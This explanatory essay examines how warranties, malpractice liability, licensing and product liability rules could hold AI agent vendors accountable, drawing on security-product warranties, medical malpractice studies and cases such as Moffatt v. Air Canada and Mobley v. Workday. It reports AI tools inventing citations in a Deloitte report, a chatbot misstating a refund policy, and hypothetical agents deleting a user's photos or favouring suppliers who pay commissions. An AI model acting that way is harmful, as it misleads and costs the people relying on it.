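Edward Golding, then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled warranties on products whose buyers don't all make claims in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (1982). In his model, the seller's incentive to improve quality depends on the payout multiplied by the share of buyers who claim. Buyers who never claim still benefit from the warranty, because other people's claims make poor quality expensive for the seller. But sellers have no incentive to make claiming as easy as possible, even if it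 would cost them nothing. A seller can advertise a larger payout and make the process more tiresome, so that fewer people collect. Golding thought that firms relying on repeat customers would have more reason to handle claims well.

Full compensation also gives the buyer less reason to be careful. In *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, Cooper and Ross (1985) modeled products whose performance depends on both the seller and the buyer, to explain why warranties usually provide incomplete cover. With an AI agent, the buyer writes the instructions, grants access to data and decides which actions need approval. Suppose that writing clear instructions costs $1 per task, and that without them the good agent's failure rate rises from 2% to 6%. Spending that $1 prevents $4 of expected losses, but a fully compensated buyer has no reason to spend it. In this example, buyers must expect to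 recover less than $75 per failure for them to take care, and more than $25 for the good vendor to be cheaper.

### What software vendors normally promise

Under an ordinary software licence, the vendor typically supplies the product "as is", disclaims the promises about quality that the law would otherwise add to the sale, and caps the damages it could owe. The law limits what a vendor can exclude, but a business whose systems are breached usually bears the cost itself, whatever security product it had bought.

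Even a warranty can disclaim promises about quality and exclude major losses. CrowdStrike sells Falcon Complete, a service that monitors a customer's computers for intruders. CrowdStrike's warranty contract for the service (2021) disclaimed any promise that the service would be free of errors or meet the customer's particular needs. It also excluded lost profits, business interruption and lost data, which are among the largest costs of a serious attack.

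In 2014, WhiteHat Security, a firm that audited its customers' security, announced the first prominent warranty against attacks. If an attacker broke in, WhiteHat would refund its fees and pay the first $250,000 of the customer's costs. It doubled this limit the next year. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) reports that WhiteHat's founder hoped warranties would drive out "snake oil", meaning security products that don't work. Other vendors followed, slowly at first. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) lists 21 warranties announced by the end of 2023, with advertised limits of up to $10 million.

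### What the warranties covered

The terms were much less generous than the announcements. Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties* (2020), examined 15 warranties on security products, relying on vendors' descriptions where they could not find the contracts. Ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product. The other five covered some consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. Four of these paid for costs such as forensic investigators, legal advice and notifying customers, and one paid only ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties, such as customers whose data had leaked.

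Exclusions varied so much that buyers could not easily compare the warranties. A back-up company excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A firm that reviewed source code covered only attacks through known vulnerabilities, which it defined partly by a list of 122. Excluding unknown vulnerabilities is understandable, since a reviewer can hardly promise to find them. Woods and Moore were more critical of a monitoring company that covered only attacks by advanced, persistent groups, because ordinary attacks are more common and presumably easier to detect.

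Most vendors required the buyer to maintain and operate the product properly, without explaining what that meant. A few were more specific. One required a new security analysis every time the buyer changed the covered software, and another made the buyer give up the ability to alter the product's settings. As Cooper and Ross's argument would suggest, vendors with stricter requirements tended to offer higher limits. Woods and Wolff found that some warranties described security duties in more detail than any policy in a sample of cyber insurance policies from 2007 to 2017.

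The advertised limits could also be misleading. Rubrik, a backup company, announced a $5 million warranty in 2021, but only customers storing 5 petabytes of data qualified for that amount. Customers with a tenth as much data or less had a limit of $250,000. Two other vendors paid at most $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer would need at least 1,000 infected machines to reach the $1 million limit.

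CrowdStrike launched its warranty in 2018, with an insurance policy from AIG to fund the payments. In the announcement, CrowdStrike's chief executive promised "no hidden caveats".

 The 2021 contract had a good many caveats:

- The limit was $100,000 for customers with fewer than 5,000 devices, $500,000 for those with up to 10,000, and $1 million above that. A customer with 4,999 devices had about $20 of cover per device.
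- CrowdStrike had to approve both the spending and the supplier in advance.
- The customer had to keep the required security settings on its covered devices at all times, and report an incident within three days of discovering it.
- The warranty excluded attackers who got in from an unprotected part of the customer's network, and those who took or deleted data through a legitimate application with valid login details.
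- If CrowdStrike's insurer refused to cover a claim, CrowdStrike owed the customer nothing.
- Disputes went to a panel of three arbitrators in California, which could easily cost more than a small claim was worth.

Even the top limit of $1 million was small next to the cost of a major breach. When the warranty came out, CyberScoop compared it with the more than $240 million that the credit bureau Equifax had reportedly spent on its breach.

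The current version, described in CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Warranty*, has a higher limit but covers only ransomware. CrowdStrike pays $2,000 per affected device, up to $1 million, or $2 million for customers who also buy its identity protection product. The older contract also covered the theft or destruction of data without a ransom demand.

### Claims paid and offers withdrawn

Vendors do not have to publish their warranty payouts, so there is little evidence on claims. Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive announced in 2022 that the company had not paid a claim in four years. Coalition sells cyber insurance, a rival product, and uses this to argue that such warranties are mostly marketing. But SC Magazine also reported in 2022 that CrowdStrike said it had never needed to pay, and presented this as a sign that the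 product worked.

Both explanations could be partly right. Coalition reports that 6.6% of large businesses made a cyber insurance claim in 2023. At that rate, even 100 large customers would make about 26 claims in four years. Many of those would involve fraudulent payments or hijacked email accounts, which the warranty was not meant to cover, and good security software should prevent some of the rest. Still, the absence of any payouts is easier to explain if the conditions were hard to meet. Woods and Wolff mention that a salesperson at another vendor boasted that it had never paid a claim. Given the vendor's size, they thought it implausible that none of its customers had suffered an incident.

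Insurers could make a warranty more expensive for vendors of weak products than for vendors of good ones, even if it never pays out, by examining the products and charging higher premiums for the weak ones. But buyers don't see those premiums.

Four of the six warranties announced before 2020 also appear to be gone, according to Coalition. Another company bought one of the vendors, WhiteHat, and a second, Cymmetria, shut down after a private equity firm acquired it, so not all of the vendors simply chose to end their warranties. Coalition's broader statement that most warranties end within five years rests on a small number of early offers, and most of the warranties that Woods and Wolff list were less than five years old when Coalition published it. Still, a buyer who expects a serious incident once in 15 years, as Coalition's claim rate implies, has good reason to worry that the vendor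 can drop the warranty at the next renewal.

### Did better products come with warranties?

Woods tested the signalling theory, which holds that better vendors offer warranties, using about 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers and other devices. The five products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others averaged 4.46. The difference is statistically significant and fits the theory.

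This finding is weak evidence that those products stopped more attacks, though. Woods acknowledges that buyers find it hard to judge how well a product stops attacks, even after installing it, and that their ratings also reflect things like customer service. A vendor with satisfied customers might also have more money to spend on a warranty. Woods worked for both the insurer Coalition and the University of Edinburgh at the time, but the finding favours warranties, so it does not obviously serve an insurer's interests.

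The best argument for these warranties is that they made vendors state the limits of their products. Woods and Moore conclude that the warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market, but discouraged vendors from exaggerating. For example, a back-up company might advertise protection against ransomware, while its warranty covers attacks that encrypt files but not threats to publish them. The warranty shows buyers that back-ups don't keep stolen data secret. Buyers benefit from this even if they never make a claim, but only if they read the contract.

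Security vendors, like AI agent vendors, monitor their customers' systems, so they can often see both the failure and whether the customer followed the rules. This could raise the detection rate, but it also leaves much of the evidence with the company that would have to pay.

### What AI agent vendors promise now

Some vendors of customer-service agents now also offer guarantees. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, offers new customers their money back within 90 days. The *Fin Guarantee* (2025) requires the customer to have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations, and refunds only the fees for Fin, up to $1 million. Fini (2025) lets companies with over a million support tickets a year cancel and owe nothing for the first 90 days if its agent misses performance benchmarks in that period.

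Intercom's refund has an advantage over the security warranties, because an unhappy customer doesn't have to prove that anything failed. But most buyers would get back far less than the $1 million limit. At the list price of $0.99 per successful outcome, a customer would need over a million successful outcomes in 90 days to reach it. A customer with 10,000 would get back about $9,900, however much damage the agent had done. The refund also doesn't protect customers if the agent gets worse after the first 90 days.

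A second offer puts more of Intercom's money at risk. Under *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee*, a customer with more than 250,000 conversations a month can apply to a programme that pays $1 million if Fin resolves fewer than 65% of them. At list price, a customer with 250,000 conversations and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so the $1 million equals about six months of fees. That is a serious commitment, although Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 76%, 11 percentage points above the guaranteed level. Other vendors can insure such promises, for example through Munich Re's cover for AI performance guarantees.

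The guarantee covers a low resolution rate but not harmful mistakes. If 1% of 250,000 monthly conversations contained an error that cost the business $200, such as a wrongly promised discount, the business would lose $6 million a year. Fin could still meet the 65% target every month.

Many AI vendors also offer service credits, which reduce a customer's bill after an outage, and copyright indemnities, which cover certain legal costs if someone sues the customer over the AI system's output. The detection rate is high for both outages and lawsuits. Neither service credits nor copyright indemnities help a manufacturer whose purchasing agent runs without interruption but keeps choosing overpriced boxes.

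### Who decides that a task is resolved

Charging only for successful work resembles a small warranty, since the vendor loses its fee when the agent fails. Fin's vendor loses at most $0.99 per conversation this way. If a bad agent fails in eight more conversations out of 100 than a good one, its vendor loses an average of about 8 cents more per conversation, even if every failure is detected. A vendor that could save 10 cents per conversation by using a cheaper model would still profit from the switch, unless enough customers noticed and left.

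Some failures go undetected. Intercom's *Fin pricing* counts a conversation as resolved if the person confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, which includes staying silent for 24 hours after Fin's last answer. The business therefore pays $0.99 even when someone gives up in frustration and closes the chat. Intercom does not charge if the person asks for a human, and it cancels the charge if they return to the same conversation for more help. The conversation would presumably still count as resolved if they phoned the company instead or took their business elsewhere.

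Marketing can overstate how strict the conditions for charging a fee are. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, says in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that the fee is payable only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved their issue. Intercom's own terms do not require confirmation.

Fin also screens sales prospects, and the pricing for this could create a conflict of interest. Intercom charges $9.99 for each prospect that Fin classifies as meeting the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for each one it rejects. The buyer can at least check the approvals later by seeing how many of those prospects were worth a salesperson's time.

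Zendesk, a competitor, applies a stricter test to support conversations. It waits for 72 hours of inactivity, then also requires its own language model to read the conversation and check that the agent's response was relevant and satisfied the request. This should catch some of the people who gave up. But Zendesk earns more when its model approves more conversations, and the text of a conversation can't show whether a promised refund arrived.

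Buyers can now do some checking themselves, because Zendesk lists the individual conversations it counted as resolved. A business could contact 200 people chosen at random from that list and ask whether their problem was solved. If most of them replied, the business would know the true share of solved problems to within about seven percentage points. A large customer could ask the vendor to base the bill on that figure.

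## Malpractice liability and licences for professionals

A warranty covers only the failures that the vendor agreed to name. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have a broader obligation, the duty of care, to work with the skill of a reasonably competent member of their profession, even if the contract never mentions it. A patient can die without the surgeon having broken this duty, because the law requires competent work, not a perfect result. This standard suits work whose outcome depends partly on luck.

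Some professionals are also fiduciaries, who owe the client a duty of loyalty. A fiduciary who takes a secret commission generally has to hand it over, even if the client can't show a loss. Once discovered, disloyalty can therefore be easier to prove than carelessness.

Licences and professional discipline work without a lawsuit. A state can forbid people to practise medicine until they have completed the required training and passed exams, and a medical board can later suspend or revoke their licences without showing that a patient lost money. But the board relies heavily on complaints, so it tends to miss failures that patients don't notice.

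### What a malpractice claimant must prove

Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, list four things that a patient has to show:

1. The doctor had a duty to treat the patient.
2. The doctor breached that duty by falling short of professional standards.
3. The breach caused an injury.
4. The injury led to losses that a court can compensate.

Breach and causation are usually the hard elements to prove. To show a breach, the patient normally needs another doctor to testify about what a competent doctor would have done. To show causation, the patient has to separate the effect of the mistake from that of the illness. A manufacturer suing over a purchasing agent would similarly need to prove that a competent buyer would have chosen another supplier, and that this supplier would have delivered the same boxes for less.

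Courtemanche and Garuccio report that 31% of US physicians have been sued for malpractice at some point in their careers, and that more than 70% of these suits ended without a payment.

### Few negligent injuries lead to claims

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how often patients injured through negligence file malpractice claims. Its researchers reviewed about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984, judged which patients had been negligently injured, and then looked for claims. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* reports that only 8 of the 280 negligently injured patients had filed one. Weighted to represent the whole state, the rate was 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

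The researchers estimated 27,179 negligent injuries across the state and counted 3,570 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. A victim's chance of claiming was lower than this ratio suggests, because most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries.

If 1.5% of negligent injuries lead to a claim, doctors would have to pay about 65 times the patient's loss on each claim to bear the full cost of their negligence, even if every claim succeeded. In a 2015 article for Jotwell, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom writes that one in six meritorious claims receives nothing. She adds that insurance is widespread and that premiums don't typically depend on a doctor's own claims, so careless doctors very rarely lose money.

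Many researchers have concluded from the poor match between injuries and claims that liability doesn't deter negligence. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* (Mello and Hemenway, 2004) disputes this by comparing claims to a screening test for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even if the test is fairly good. Negligent injuries occurred in only about 1% of the hospital stays in the Harvard study, so a tiny claim rate among the other 99% produced most of the claims. A negligently injured patient was still about 12 times as likely to claim as the average patient (1.53% against 0.13%), so negligence did raise a doctor's risk of a lawsuit, although the risk stayed low.

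### Patients who cannot sue

The threat of a lawsuit might make doctors more careful (deterrence). It might also make them order tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves (defensive medicine), which resembles the over-treatment in the laboratory markets. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot, and check whether any extra treatment improves health.

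Active-duty US military personnel cannot sue over their treatment by military doctors at a base hospital. Their family members and retired personnel can, and so can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital, including active-duty personnel. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared active-duty patients with other patients on base, then made the same comparison at civilian hospitals. Subtracting one gap from the other gives an estimate of the effect of immunity from lawsuits that excludes general differences between the hospitals and between the groups of patients.

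Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of 15 base hospitals, which pushed some active-duty patients into civilian hospitals, where they could sue. According to their appendix, a closure reduced by 23% the chance that a patient living nearby would receive inpatient care at any military hospital. The main sample covered about 2.45 million admissions between 2003 and 2013.

Both methods gave similar results. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), NBER's summary of the working paper, reports 22% less diagnostic testing. Deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents did not measurably increase. The extra care doctors gave patients who could sue therefore looks mostly defensive.

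Liability may still prevent some harm. Fewer than one in 200 of these patients died within 90 days, so the study could have missed a small increase in deaths. Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, and doctors who earn a fee for each test may respond differently to liability. Doctors on base also treat family members who can sue. If these doctors treat all their patients the same way, the study would understate the effect of liability.

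Liability does not always lead to more treatment. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber (2020) found suggestive evidence that immunity from liability increased caesarean births in the military system, again without measurable harm to patients.

### What happened when states capped damages

Many US states cap what a court can award for pain and suffering. California's cap was $250,000 and Wisconsin's was $750,000. A cap reduces what careless professionals may have to pay, so if liability deters carelessness, injuries should rise after a state adopts one.

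Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied US hospital records from 1979 to 2005. After a state adopted a cap on malpractice damages, hospital deaths from selected conditions such as heart attacks and strokes rose by 0.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the confidence interval extended up to a 6.6% rise. Preventable complications in childbirth fell by 1.2%, with a confidence interval extending up to a 6.9% rise. Cancer screening rates hardly changed, although missed cancers are a common reason for lawsuits.

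Most other studies have similar findings. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Outside childbirth, 15 of the 20 studies of patient deaths found no link with liability risk, and the other five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review had pooled subtle changes in state law with very different measures, such as insurance premiums, which may have hidden a real effect. Doctors also tend to know little about their own state's law, so changing it may not change how worried they are.

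Courtemanche and Garuccio, who had funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, also conclude that caps generally did not worsen patients' outcomes. They find that caps reduced the use of services other than diagnostic tests and childbirth procedures. The studies conflict on diagnostic tests, and one found that caps increased spending on imaging for older patients. This makes the 22% drop in the military study look less typical.

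The main evidence for deterrence is *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which found more preventable injuries in hospitals after states adopted caps. An earlier version of the study, described by Engstrom in Jotwell, compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, and found a 10% to 15% increase in a broad range of avoidable injuries. The increase came gradually, and most of the mistakes were not fatal, which may explain why studies of deaths soon after a reform missed it. But the study used hospital billing records, which leave out many injuries, and something else may have changed in those five states. The research fits a modest effect on non-fatal mistakes better than a large effect on quality.

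### Changing the standard of care

Damage caps limit how much a patient can recover for a breach. Frakes and Jena also studied what happens when a state changes the definition of a breach. Malpractice law mostly defers to custom, so courts hold doctors to a standard that doctors as a group set. A doctor who already does what other doctors do has little legal reason to do better, however large the damages.

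Some states used to compare doctors with others in their own area and later switched to a national standard. Where care had been worse than the national average, this raised the legal standard, and quality improved:

| Measure | Fall after the switch, in states that started below average |
|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | 8% to 9% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | 22% to 47% |
| Serious tears during childbirth | 13% to 29% |
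| Preventable childbirth complications | 40% to 42% |

The ranges come from analyses with different controls. In states that started above average, the switch let doctors provide worse care without breaking the law, but quality didn't measurably fall.

Some of these effects are surprisingly large for a change in a legal rule. States that start with poor results may also improve for other reasons, although Frakes and Jena found no sign that these states were already catching up before the switch. In the 2016 journal version, they write more cautiously that quality "may improve" when the standard rises. Still, the comparison suggests that a demanding standard matters more than larger damages. If courts judged AI agents by vendors' usual practice, vendors could meet the standard with little testing as long as they all tested equally little.

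### Do licences raise quality?

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied transactions on a large platform where customers hire people for home improvements. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence, and a separate consumer survey supported this. Some evidence suggested that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more demand or more satisfied customers.

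Customer satisfaction is a poor test here, though, because a homeowner may never learn that the wiring is dangerous. Studies that measure health or safety directly are more informative.

The economist Morris Kleiner has reviewed this research several times since 2000, and generally finds that licensing raises prices and practitioners' pay, with little evidence of better quality. He and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from states with different licensing rules for dentists. Recruits from the stricter states did not have healthier teeth, but dental care there cost more. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of the 12 studies it covered.

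Licensing has worked in some cases. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states and cities began to require licences at different times, and estimate that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%. Many midwives at the time had little formal training, so a basic requirement could exclude or improve some dangerous ones. The dentists in Kleiner and Kudrle's study were all licensed already, and the stricter states had harder requirements. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, and suggests that a minimum standard helps most in a market with many incompetent sellers.

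A vendor can change an agent after its exam, or relaunch it under another name if the agent loses its licence. A licensing scheme for agents would therefore have to cover the vendor as well and require new tests after major updates.

### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report came out in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the errors and told journalists.

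Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on 22 August the department sent Deloitte a journalist's list of errors and asked for an answer the same day. The list named two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte later acknowledged that it had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but said Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors.

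The final payment depended on the report meeting "professional quality standards". The department asked for that payment of A$97,587.11 back on this basis and because Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value.

In a negligence case, the department would have had to prove that the errors caused it a loss. Under the contract, it only had to show that the report fell short of a required standard, and anyone could confirm from a library catalogue that a cited book did not exist. But the department had published the report without noticing the errors. It could enforce the contract because an outsider happened to know the field well enough to be suspicious.

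The refund left open whether the rest of the review was sound. Deloitte did its own check of the report under its chief risk officer, corrected the citations and the case summary, and stated that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. A mistake in the analysis of the welfare system would have been much harder for Rudge or a journalist to find than these errors. If AI-assisted work contains both kinds of error, refunds like this one will mainly penalise firms for the kind that is easy to look up.

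### What an AI agent vendor would need

Malpractice claims depend on records. The Harvard researchers could identify negligence decades ago because hospitals kept notes on each patient. An AI agent can keep a much more complete record than a busy doctor, including every supplier it contacted and every price it saw. But only a third of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index offered detailed action records. A buyer would want the contract to require such records and to give the buyer a copy, since the vendor has little reason to preserve evidence against itself.

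Expert witnesses could be more useful in cases about AI agents than in cases about doctors, because an expert could repeat an agent's task but not a surgeon's operation. The expert could run the same purchasing task through the same agent a hundred times and count the errors, or give it to three competing agents. This requires the vendor to keep the old version, its instructions and the data it was given, and to let the expert use them. An experienced purchasing manager could also judge the agent's choice without knowing anything about AI.

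The lack of an established standard of care is a bigger gap. Doctors have training requirements, clinical guidelines and accepted practice, whereas vendors have no comparable agreement on how much testing or supervision an agent needs. A court could compare the agent with a competent human doing the same job, or with other agents. A contract can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting its own standard, as the department's did, preferably one more precise than "professional quality".

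Vendors of AI agents often have no duty of loyalty equivalent to a professional's. ZwillGen notes that an AI developer does not automatically owe a fiduciary duty to its system's users, although a wealth manager or law firm that deploys the system may owe one to its clients. Product liability doesn't fill this gap well, because a purchasing agent that favours suppliers who pay commission may be working exactly as designed. ZwillGen suggests a model from US pension law, which treats a company as a fiduciary to the extent that it controls a pension plan's assets or gives the plan paid investment advice. A similar rule could apply to vendors whose agents decide how to spend a customer's money. Until there is one, buyers can ask for a contract that bans commissions from suppliers and lets an auditor check the vendor's accounts.

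Finally, a successful claimant needs a defendant who can pay. Most doctors have malpractice insurance. Deloitte could easily afford its refund, although its letters include a notice that a statutory scheme limits its liability. The largest AI companies could also pay substantial damages, but many agents come from start-ups. If a faulty update cost each of 2,000 customers $50,000, the vendor would owe $100 million at once. A start-up with $10 million left could pay each customer at most $5,000.

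## Legal liability for AI agents: the Air Canada chatbot and the EU product liability rules

AI agents have no settled standard of care yet, but a harmed customer can still sue under older rules. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied the ordinary law on misleading statements to a chatbot. For some kinds of harm, new EU rules make software vendors liable even if they were careful. Neither the Canadian ruling nor the EU rules would help much if a business's agent made poor purchases that went unnoticed.

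### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week, and spent almost three months writing to the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

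In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

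The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Nobody had presented evidence about how the airline built or tested the chatbot, so in practice the ruling came close to strict liability. Rivers awarded CA$812.02, made up of CA$650.88 for the difference in fares, CA$36.14 in interest and CA$125 in fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

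Moffatt won without a lawyer, partly because the mistake was easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, the airline's own page contradicted that answer, and the loss could be calculated by simple subtraction. If the chatbot had instead recommended a more expensive flight than necessary, there might have been no sign of a mistake.

The decision protects customers of a firm that deploys a chatbot, but it does not settle whether the firm can recover the money from its vendor, because Air Canada was the only defendant. A firm that bought its chatbot would have to rely on the purchase contract, which may well cap damages. If 5,000 passengers had received the same answer and lost the same amount, their refunds would total about CA$3.3 million, and a vendor with a CA$100,000 cap would pay about 3% of that.

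### What the EU directive covers

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harms. Software, including AI systems that customers use online, counts as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update can make an older agent a new product under the directive. Open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

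Only natural persons can claim, though others can sue on their behalf or take over their claims. The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damage, does not count. Nor do privacy breaches or discrimination on their own.

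Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. The directive's introductory recitals distinguish safety from fitness for use, so an agent can be useless without being defective. They also make clear that a vendor whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

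Because the vendor holds most of the evidence, the directive makes proof easier. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the vendor must disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. A court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm. This can include a legal duty to keep logs.
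- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link too. In technically complex cases, claimants who would still find proof excessively difficult need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. One example of such difficulty in the recitals is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

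A vendor can also escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the product's release, but not if the cause was software or an update under its control, or a missing safety update. Without this exception, vendors could use the defence for agents that change every month. Another defence applies when scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. AI vendors may use it often, since nobody can fully explain how a large model works. It should fail if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem, and countries can remove it for some types of product. Courts can reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault. A contract cannot reduce the vendor's liability to the injured person.

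### Two buyers under the directive

Suppose a consumer asks an agent to remove duplicate files from her cloud storage, and it deletes 9,000 family photos, most of which had no duplicate. She has a good claim, because a court could well call this an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. She could also ask for the agent's action log. The vendor might reply that she approved the deletion without looking at the list.

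The amount she can recover is less certain. If a data-recovery firm restores the photos for €1,200, she can claim €1,200. If she has a free back-up, she has probably lost nothing that the directive compensates. If the photos are gone for good, her financial loss may be close to zero, because family photos have no market price. Compensation for distress depends on national law, so she could receive less for losing the photos permanently than for paying to have them restored. She cannot claim for any files in the folder that she also used for work.

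The food manufacturer whose purchasing agent overpays for boxes has no claim under the directive, even if it loses €200,000 a year. A company is not a natural person, the overpayment is a pure economic loss, and an agent that bargains badly is not unsafe. The manufacturer also cannot use the directive's rules on disclosure and proof. A consumer whose shopping agent pays €300 too much for a flight would have no claim either, and neither would Moffatt, who lost only money. All of them would have to rely on contract law or other national rules, which the directive leaves in place.

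Even the consumer's rights depend on where she lives, because EU directives take effect mainly through national laws. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria was behind schedule, and as of 4 December its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Until a country passes its law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but consumers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

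A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove for a broader range of losses, though only in claims outside contract law. The European Commission has withdrawn it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by the economists De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), attributes some of the remaining legal uncertainty in the EU to this withdrawal.

### Mobley v. Workday and the position in the United States

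The most closely watched American case concerns people affected by an AI system they did not buy. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations.

The law firm Proskauer reports that in July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Employers had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them on to an interview. In June 2026 the court added that under California law, Workday's liability does not depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the company can be directly liable for its own part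 in regulated hiring activities. In both rulings, the court decided only that the claims could go ahead, and no court has found that the software discriminated.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Workday argues that employers made the decisions, and that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored most of these applicants. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Rejected applicants cannot see what the software did, so their case depends heavily on records held by Workday and its customers.

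The case would not compensate Workday's customers, because the claimants are job applicants, and an employer that bought a discriminatory tool could still be sued itself. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument like Air Canada's, but claimants must still prove their case.

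Neither law gives a buyer a new right to recover its losses from the vendor. HCAMag's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* reports legal experts' advice that employers negotiate audit rights and clearer indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's legal costs or damages. American product liability law generally leads to the same result as the EU directive when an agent overpays suppliers. Under the economic loss rule, a business that has lost only money usually has to sue under its contract.

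### Strict liability, negligence and vendors that cannot pay

A vendor may take different precautions under a negligence rule, which penalises only carelessness, than under strict liability. In the following example, an agent harms people who have no contract with the vendor.

| Vendor's precautions | Cost per year | Remaining harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
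| Testing every update | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Testing and better training data | $350,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |

A court can check whether the vendor ran tests, but would struggle to judge its training data. Under a negligence rule that requires testing, the vendor runs the tests and owes nothing for the remaining $400,000 of harm, so it has no financial reason to improve the data. Under strict liability, it also spends $150,000 on better data, because this saves $300,000 in damages. Strict liability can therefore encourage precautions that courts struggle to judge. It also adds the cost of any harm that still occurs to the agent's price, which discourages customers from using a risky agent for trivial jobs.

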